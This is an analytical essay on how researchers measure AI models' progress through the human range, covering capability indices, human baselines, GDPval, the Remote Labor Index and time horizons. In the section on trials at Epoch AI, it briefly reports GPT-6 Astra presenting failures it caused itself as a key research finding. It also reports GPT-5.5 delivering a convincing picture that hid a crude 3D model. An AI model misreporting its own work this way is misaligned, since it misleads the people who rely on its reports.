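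These times are much shorter than the decades AI Impacts found for chess and Go, but each covers only part of the human range. The IQ scores rose by 2.3 SDs and the virology scores by 1.7. At 1 to 1.5 SDs a year, models would cross a range of 6 SDs in four to six years, which is close to Yudkowsky's count of five.

The four cases also overrepresent fast climbs. They come from tests that someone can score, in subjects where models improved enough to attract attention. Including GPT-4's GRE writing score would have added a row with no climb. Epoch AI would like to add benchmarks from outside mathematics and programming to its records, but few have results for enough models.

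The cases also don't show whether progress slows near the top, as the rank-order model predicts. The bots' score on Metaculus barely changed between spring and summer 2026, but the margin of error is too wide to call that a plateau. In mathematics, models went from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis in only 16 months, with an expert's help.

A developer could settle much of the disagreement about the rate by comparing two models trained by the same methods, one with ten times the compute of the other. Greenblatt's estimate implies that their scores on a new IQ test would differ by 15 points, while Dearnaley's implies 50, so even a rough test could show which estimate is closer. Dearnaley has suggested a more detailed version that would use unpublished questions, measure how quickly success on each one rises among people and among models, and compare the widths of the curves.

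To measure how many years models take to pass through the human range, researchers most need people to keep taking the tests. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace its two-year-old baseline. In virology, a test could be given to several hundred experts every year, with new questions each time and the exact version of each model recorded. This would show whether models take months or years to climb from the 94th percentile to the level of the best virologist in the world.

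## Whether people and models can be placed on one scale

Virology, mathematics and forecasting each have their own scale, and models score near the maximum on most tests within a few years. A capability index avoids both problems by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. If people can be placed on the same scale, a single graph could show when models passed the average person, the expert and the best person in the world. Otherwise, the dates on that graph will depend on which benchmarks the index includes.

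### How a capability index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The curve is again logistic, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out an abstract rule from a few examples. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

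| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, as long as they are close to its difficulty. Models far above that level all score nearly 100%.

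The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 80% on the easier test and 20% on the harder one. The harder test must then be 2.8 units more difficult. If a second model takes only the easier test and scores 50%, and a third takes only the harder test and scores 50%, the third is 2.8 units more capable than the second.

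The paper applied this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The scores determine only relative positions, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose fixed points. The paper gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

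On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81% of the variation on average, which is good for a method that describes each model with a single number. Capability also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

### The index in late 2026

The index combines about 40 benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names both models as the leaders on the index, although neither did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of employees.

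Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The trend for reasoning models, which used data from before GPT-6 Astra, put the best score at about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval, so it could mark the start of faster progress or just be an unusually good model. It is easy to see an acceleration too early. The Rosetta Stone paper's detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when tested on simulated histories without any acceleration.

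Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a score means nothing on its own. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months. A model's score can also change when the model has not, because Epoch AI adds results and revises its methods. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169.

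*General capability*, a forum essay, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks may show which of two models is better without showing by how much. Stretching the top half of the scale would keep the models in the same order but turn steady progress into acceleration. The logistic curve does give the units some meaning, since ten points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But ten points near the top may be worth much more, or much less, to a user than ten points near the bottom. This uncertainty about distances matters most for forecasts. Order alone is enough to tell whether a model has already passed a group of people, but predicting when it will pass the next group also requires knowing the distance left.

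### People entered as if they were models

In March 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* put people on the scale by treating each group of them as another model. The lab's researchers collected human scores from published work and sorted them into four main groups:

- average humans, mostly crowd workers
- skilled generalists, who are highly educated but not in the subject of the test
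- domain experts, usually with a PhD in the subject
- top performers, such as Olympiad medallists

They also included committees of experts, each scored by its members' average or majority vote. Then they drew a straight line through the best models' scores over time and noted when the line reached each group's score.

| Group | Capability | Date when models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | December 2022 |
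| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On these figures, models take 4 years and 10 months to go from the average person to top performers, which is close to Yudkowsky's count of five years. Domain experts are exactly halfway between the two, both in capability and in time. The crossing looks steady and gradual, as it always will when progress is drawn as a straight line.

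The level of top performers is the least certain. It depends on two scores of 90%, one by the best player on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from pictures, and the other by a three-time Olympiad gold medallist on hard competition mathematics. Most of the other groups have only two to four scores each. The lab's 95% interval for the crossing runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but leaves out uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale.

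The strongest model in the lab's data was GPT-5, at 2.81. We can roughly place newer models by comparing the lab's scale with Epoch AI's index. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 appear on both, and their positions imply that one unit on the lab's scale equals about 19 points on Epoch's. Top human performers would then be at about 183 on Epoch's index, 9 points above Fable 5.2. If models gain 14 points a year, they would close that gap by mid-2027, slightly earlier than the lab projected. The conversion is crude because the two scales use different sets of benchmarks.

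### Why the lab removed eight benchmarks

The lab's dates apply only to technical and scientific tests. Before fitting the curves, its researchers removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande. Most of these test common sense or simple visual reasoning, which is easy for people and has been hard for AI. When the researchers kept all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

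The formula gives this odd result because a benchmark's difficulty depends mostly on how badly models do on it, and most of the scores for average people come from tests on which models did badly. Suppose that models' results give a common-sense test a difficulty of 4 and a science exam a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. If average people score 95% on the common-sense test, their estimated capability is 6.9. If experts score 80% on the science exam, theirs is 4.4. Experts would surely do well on the common-sense test too, but if nobody has given it to them, their estimate stays at 4.4.

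To test this explanation, the lab filled some of the gaps with invented scores, giving generalists and experts 100% wherever average humans had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average humans, who still ranked higher than they should. The lab thought this was probably because it had no scores for average humans on hard tests.

Removing the eight benchmarks puts people in a sensible order, but it also removes many of the tests on which people were furthest ahead of models. The single scale then works better partly because tests that fit it poorly are gone. Models passed crowd workers in December 2022 on exam questions, which crowd workers do poorly on, so that date doesn't show when models passed them at common sense.

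### Four axes instead of one

At the end of August 2026 the lab tried again with all the benchmarks and four scales. Each model or group of people now has four abilities, and each benchmark gives each ability its own weight:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the weights, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score expected from guessing.

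This formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, unlike the method of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but repeated runs did not converge on an answer.

The researchers did not choose the axes in advance. They named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
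|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual physics) | Probably above average humans, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA (PhD-level science), FrontierMath, questions on hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
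| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Unclear, because no leading model has taken the main tests |

If recent trends continue, models will reach the level of domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028, and in agentic capabilities they will pass committees of domain experts by mid-2027. The lab made no forecast for the legacy axis, where people rank above models only because the comparison uses models from mid-2024 or earlier.

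On the March analysis's single scale, models reached the level of domain experts in 2025 and were still well below top performers, but on the scientific axis every model since 2023 ranks above every group of people. The lab attributes this to the tests, which reward knowing a little about the whole of a subject. On the chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. A chemist usually knows one branch of chemistry well, while a model has read about all of them. The early date is therefore better evidence of memory than of the ability to do research.

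### What the lab had to assume

Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each model or group of people. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit so little data equally well, and at first the lab's runs split between two sets of axes. The lab solved this by adding two assumptions.

The analysis makes two assumptions. The first, which the data cannot overrule, is that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second, which the data can overrule, is that each new release in a family of models, such as Claude Opus, will probably be better than the last, and by more if more time has passed. With both assumptions, all the runs found the same axes.

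The ordering of people is plausible, but the analysis can't test it. If chemists were worse than crowd workers at abstract puzzles, the four-axis version could not show it. The lab got a sensible order in March by removing benchmarks, and in August it required the analysis to produce one.

The extra axes seem to capture real differences, since the four-axis version predicted scores the researchers had left out much better than a single scale did. But four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, on average 2.7 units lower in agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher in fluid intelligence. By those placements, models would be about to pass every human group at agentic tasks, but even the best model would remain below the average person in fluid intelligence.

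The two solutions fit the scores equally well. The solution a run reaches can depend on where it starts, so the six-to-four split doesn't mean that the more common solution has a 60% chance of being right. The solutions agree on the leading models but differ on people and 18 older or smaller models, so more tests of leading models alone are unlikely to show which is right.

### The ARC-AGI results of November 2026

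ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI, is one of the three benchmarks that define the fluid-intelligence axis, so new scores on it are an early test of the forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the tests, verified a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On the original ARC-AGI, crowd workers had scored 77% and a panel of science and engineering graduates 98%. Astra's score on the harder version suggests that models may have reached the level of domain experts several months before spring 2027. It is also hard to reconcile with the four runs that put August's best models below the average person.

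ARC-AGI-3 places the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a score of 99.9% for that model. In November, Mowshowitz reported a verified 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, behind Fable 5.2 at 79%.

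Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than expected from the general index. On a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, a rise from 1% to 79% takes about 28 index points, but the best score on the index rose by only about 15 between March and November. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a much steeper curve, or models improved at its puzzles faster than at most other things, perhaps because developers were working on those puzzles.

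Scores near the top of a benchmark are a poor guide to how far ahead a model is. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of Epoch AI's index. One set of results gives a model's capability to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% on a nearly saturated benchmark gives it only to within 4 points. At 14 points a year, 4 points is more than three months of progress.

The puzzles also cover only part of what people call fluid intelligence. If the newest models still can't count tangled loops, the fluid-intelligence axis may combine two abilities, abstract reasoning and visual perception, that improve at different rates.

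### One factor or several among models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, which makes a single index useful. Ruan and colleagues described almost all the variation between models with three numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two were enough for most of it. The one that accounted for more of the variation roughly matched general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it describes a profile common among Claude models, strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

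Other researchers have described models' abilities with several separate factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found factors that included reasoning and comprehension. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that such studies partly measured model size. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

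Kearns used models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then built a statistical model that explicitly included the language models' size, and no single factor dominated. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

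But the factor probably split because Kearns had transformed the scores to undo the flattening of the logistic curve near 0% and 100%, not because he had added size. An analysis of the transformed scores without information about size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The number of factors therefore depends heavily on a technical choice about how to treat percentages. Kearns's model predicted unseen tasks somewhat better than Ruan's method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

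Three factors can still have a common cause. All three rose with model size in Kearns's results, as one would expect if a larger network trained on more text improves at most things. The evidence for a strong common factor among models is therefore good, but the evidence about how many smaller factors there are is weaker.

The differences between leading models are real but small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, compared with Claude Fable 5.1's 167 for software engineering. Astra's 6-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a rival index, with Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra overall but behind it in robotics.

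The gaps between people and models are much larger. On the lab's scientific axis, models were ahead of domain experts by 2023, while the lab's forecast for fluid intelligence was 2027. Even if the ARC-AGI results bring that forward to late 2026, the two dates are about three years apart. A single scale may therefore be wrong by years when it compares models with people, even if it is accurate to within months when it compares models with each other.

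Models can pass an expert at different times in different skills, even if one factor explains every difference between models and one factor explains every difference between people. Suppose that the first generation of models scores 2 points in science and 1 in puzzles, and that each later generation gains the same amount again. An average person scores 1 in science and 5 in puzzles, and an expert scores 4 and 6. Within each group, whichever is better at science is also better at puzzles. Yet models pass the expert at science in the third generation and at puzzles only in the seventh. If the two scores are averaged, models pass the expert in the fourth generation, when they are far ahead in science (8 points to 4) and still behind in puzzles (4 to 6).

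### Filling in the missing scores

To find out whether people and models share a scale, researchers need to give both the same questions. A few hundred people, from crowd workers to leading specialists, could each answer a sample of questions from all four kinds of benchmark, including questions that seem far too easy or hard for them. Current models would answer the same questions. Researchers could then estimate each question's difficulty twice, once from people's answers and once from models' answers.

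If the two sets of difficulties matched across all the questions, apart from the choice of units, a single scale would be justified. If they matched only within each axis, comparing people and models would require four scales, and forecasters would have to give a separate date for each. If they didn't match even within an axis, a claim such as "models have reached expert level" would apply only to the test it was based on.

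The study would have to record individual answers. Both the Rosetta Stone method and the lab's analyses use average scores, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it twice the influence without adding any information. An average also can't show whether people and models failed the same questions.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Developers could run the older question-answering tests on current models to see whether people are still ahead on the legacy axis. Experts could take the common-sense tests that so far have human scores only from crowd workers. Their scores would replace part of the lab's assumed ordering with data. The lab also wants to fit its model to older results and check the forecasts against later releases. Checking the fluid intelligence forecasts requires experts to solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles under the same conditions as the models.

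## Whether matching people on tests means matching them at work

Whether a model beats the human score depends on who took the test and under what conditions, details that benchmark papers often leave out. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated how long people had to answer, so readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people glanced at each picture or studied it.

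### How a human score comes about

*StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from pictures, describes its human baseline more fully than most. Thirty adults answered 60 questions on laptops. They could zoom in and take as long as they liked, but they couldn't use a calculator, search the web or sketch. Reasoning models can write out their intermediate steps, so people without paper are at a disadvantage that the final scores don't show. The participants were chosen because they were easy to recruit, and the paper uses their scores only to check that the questions make sense to people.

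Small samples add random error. If individual scores have an SD of 15 percentage points, the average of 30 people is accurate to within about 5 points, but the average of five is accurate only to within about 13. Pay also affects scores, because crowd workers who are paid a fixed sum per question earn more by rushing.

The way researchers combine people's answers can also change whether a model outscores them. Suppose three people each answer 80% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. A model that scores 85% would beat their average but lose to their majority vote.

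*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. These details would make baselines easier to interpret, but an exam still wouldn't measure performance at work. A law firm would have learned little from GPT-4's bar exam result about how the model would handle a client's case, even if the comparison group had been perfect.

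### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested models on pieces of professional work instead of exam questions. The team, at OpenAI, built the benchmark in three steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose work is mostly digital. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
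2. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional delivered. The average task takes an expert seven hours.
3. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's product with models' products, without labels showing who had made which. A comparison took them more than an hour on average.

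Graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, to be at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. Some of the models' losses came from flaws that were easy to fix. For example, more than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files eliminated the squares, and its win rate rose by 5 points.

A model can reach the 50% mark, usually called parity, while losing more often than it wins, because ties count in its favour. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, a model at 50% would win 40% of the time and lose 50%. Parity places a model near the middle of a group of experienced professionals, well below the top of the human range. The verdicts are partly a matter of taste, since two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. Some graders could probably guess which work came from a model, because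 OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Models closed the remaining gap on GDPval within months. According to Anson Ho's essay *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with people by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed it. Yet the economic effects of AI remained muted, and Ho concluded that GDPval was falling short as an early indicator of automation.

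Slow adoption could explain the muted effects. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They built GDPval because economic statistics lag behind what a technology can do. If they are right, a few months without visible effects prove little.

But GDPval also leaves out much of what makes work hard. Each request contains all the context, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. Models did worse when the team removed some of that context. The tasks also involve no conversations with colleagues, no proprietary software and little unwritten knowledge. Epoch AI's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, also from February 2026, concluded that models would become more useful as they improved on such tests, but that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation.

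Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They prefer to test leading models in the fields where AI will matter most, such as chip design and biology, and had just released a rival benchmark that does so. GDPval's broader selection is more useful for comparing models with the workforce, though theirs may be better for comparing the newest models with each other.

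### Models at work for Epoch AI

Trying models in an organisation that would gladly use them can show whether slow adoption or inadequate work limits their use. In February 2026, Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job.

| Task | Result | When Ho expects an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model | A working page with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
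| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Stilted and inaccurate, even after about forty comments | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The last task takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious copying. He gave the agents no more than a 10% chance of completing any of the three tasks by the end of 2026.

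In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a larger trial that October, with six models and 11 tasks. According to *The Epoch Brief*, the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. The researchers gave each model its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help. They graded the results against a checklist of what they would expect from a human colleague.

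Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the items on average, which is very different from completing 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who read only the report would believe this finding, and checking it would mean going back through the experiment. When asked for a graphic, Fable 5.1 included so much information that it was hard to read, although it had many examples of Epoch's style to work from.

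On 17 November Epoch AI published another test by Hong, in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models met the standard for an employee.

These trials are good evidence that slow adoption isn't the whole explanation, since Epoch was ready to hand over any task that a model did well enough. It had already partly automated basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. The researchers then removed that task from the test. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score low, which makes it a poor measure of progress. Eleven tasks at one research organisation also can't represent work in general.

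### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how much remote work AI can automate, and covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and 3D design. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a success if a client would accept the agent's work as equally good. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

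The score rose partly because the models improved and partly because the newer ones had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the money ran out. Even so, 15.8% is low for systems that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis analysis placed about level with skilled generalists on long tasks.

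A quick inspection can miss serious faults in a model's work. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of the room, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25%. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it overrated the newest ones because finding their faults requires skilled use of professional software, which the models themselves also do badly.

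### Time horizons

METR, which assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic, measures ability in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise and then ran models on the same tasks. A logistic curve relates a model's chance of success to the time that people need:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

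Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as about 55 minutes at a 50% success rate and 20 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 1.4, which gives the task length at any other success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler explanation, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, so the 50% horizon is enough to calculate the others.

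| Success rate | Task length on the logistic curve | Task length with a constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 151 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 50% | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | Under 1 minute |

The constant-risk version gives a figure close to METR's 20 minutes without using that figure as an input. On either curve, a model that completes hour-long tasks about half the time is almost perfectly reliable only on tasks of a minute or two.

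Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks that models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, if the drop in success on longer tasks stays as steep, models take about ten months to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80% of the time, and almost three years to reach 99%. An employer who needs near-certain results will therefore wait much longer than one who can tolerate failures.

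GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and o3's was about 110 minutes in 2025. In February 2026 Epoch AI expected models to succeed half the time on tasks of about a day by the end of the year. Doubling every seven months from o3's release in April 2025 would have taken the horizon to about 13 hours by December 2026. Doubling every four months, the pace that Epoch's capability index suggests, would have taken it to about 59 hours. In July *The Epoch Brief* reported a best score of 56% on MirrorCode, a test in which models work for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long.

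Unlike percentiles, time horizons don't depend on how well a comparison group scored, and they can keep rising after a model passes the best person, because researchers can always add longer tasks. But they still depend on whom researchers time, and a model's horizon is longer when those people are new to the work. A horizon also doesn't show where a model stands in the human range, since an average engineer and a brilliant one might both finish a task, the second in a fifth of the time.

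The biggest weakness is the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that human time is a good guide to difficulty across METR's 228 software tasks, although the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The assumption can fail on other tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that computers can score all the tasks in METR's original set automatically, and that models fail some spatial puzzles outside it that people solve very quickly. Ho cites a finding that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between 3 and 8 minutes.

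On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' performance did not decline as projects got longer. Models can finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Claims like "models can now do a day's work" are therefore safe only for well-specified software tasks.

### Being right every time

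Reliability matters even on easy tasks. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models scored at least 96% on a single try but 86% when they had to be right consistently. At work, small error rates add up over tasks with many steps. If each of twenty steps has a 97% chance of success, all twenty go right only 54% of the time.

Models, like workers, can correct mistakes they notice. METR's horizons reflect a model's recovery from its own errors during a run. A model that repaired half of its errors in the twenty-step example would finish correctly 74% of the time, provided it didn't spoil anything that was already right. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that models can spoil correct answers when researchers ask them to reconsider. It also describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely, though the model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate over 100 turns when it reasoned before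 answering.

The choice of questions for *Humanity's First Exam* may exaggerate the problem. *HumanSightBench* (2026) instead aims to show that people can answer its questions, regardless of how models do on them. Models still showed consistent weaknesses in visual perception across its 2,876 questions. Those weaknesses matter in office work, much of which is reading screens and clicking in the right place, as Ho's agents had to do when they moved his article.

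### The value of a model that can't do the whole job

Gaps like these have closed quickly before. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and that its remaining gaps no longer came from simple errors. He added that most jobs involve much more than using a computer.

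Language models can pass the lower part of the human range much faster than the top. *The Epoch Brief* reports that leading models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty within six months. At the hardest setting, the best model won only 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top players.

A model can also be useful long before it matches an employee. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries a model first, checks the result and does the work themselves if it isn't good enough. If the work takes the expert four hours and the model gets one attempt, the expert's average time depends on how long checking takes.

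| Model's success rate | If checking takes 30 minutes | If checking takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1.3 hours | 3.8 hours |

The model saves time when its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the working time. In the first column, a success rate of 13% would be enough. In the second, the model must succeed more than 75% of the time, so even a model that matches professionals might save no time. This helps explain why programmers, who can often test code automatically, could benefit from models earlier than people whose work requires slow expert review.

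A model that saves employees time on tasks is still some way from replacing them. Ho expects employees to move to the remaining tasks as models take over others. If a model wrote better questions for a podcast, for example, the interviewer would still have to understand the answers and think of good follow-ups. Employees also improve with practice. In July 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported little evidence that models improved when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game.

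### A trial inside companies

To find out whether test scores carry over to work, researchers would have to study tasks as they arrive in companies, before anyone has tidied them up. Managers would assign each task at random to a model or an employee, and reviewers would judge the result without knowing which had produced it. The companies would record whether they accepted the work, how long checking and repairs took, and how serious the mistakes were. Researchers would keep tasks in the study even after models had mastered them.

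Several people should do each task, from new recruits to the best employees. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent's work with one professional's, so it doesn't show how often a second professional would match the first. If the second matched the first only half the time, Fable 5's 15.8% would be almost a third of the human rate.

If models did as well in such a trial as on GDPval, slow adoption would be the main reason for the muted economic effects. If they did much worse, the companies' records would show whether the cause was missing context, poor judgement or unreliability. Repeating the trial every six months would also directly measure how long models take to pass through the human range at work, from a new recruit's acceptance rate to the best employee's.
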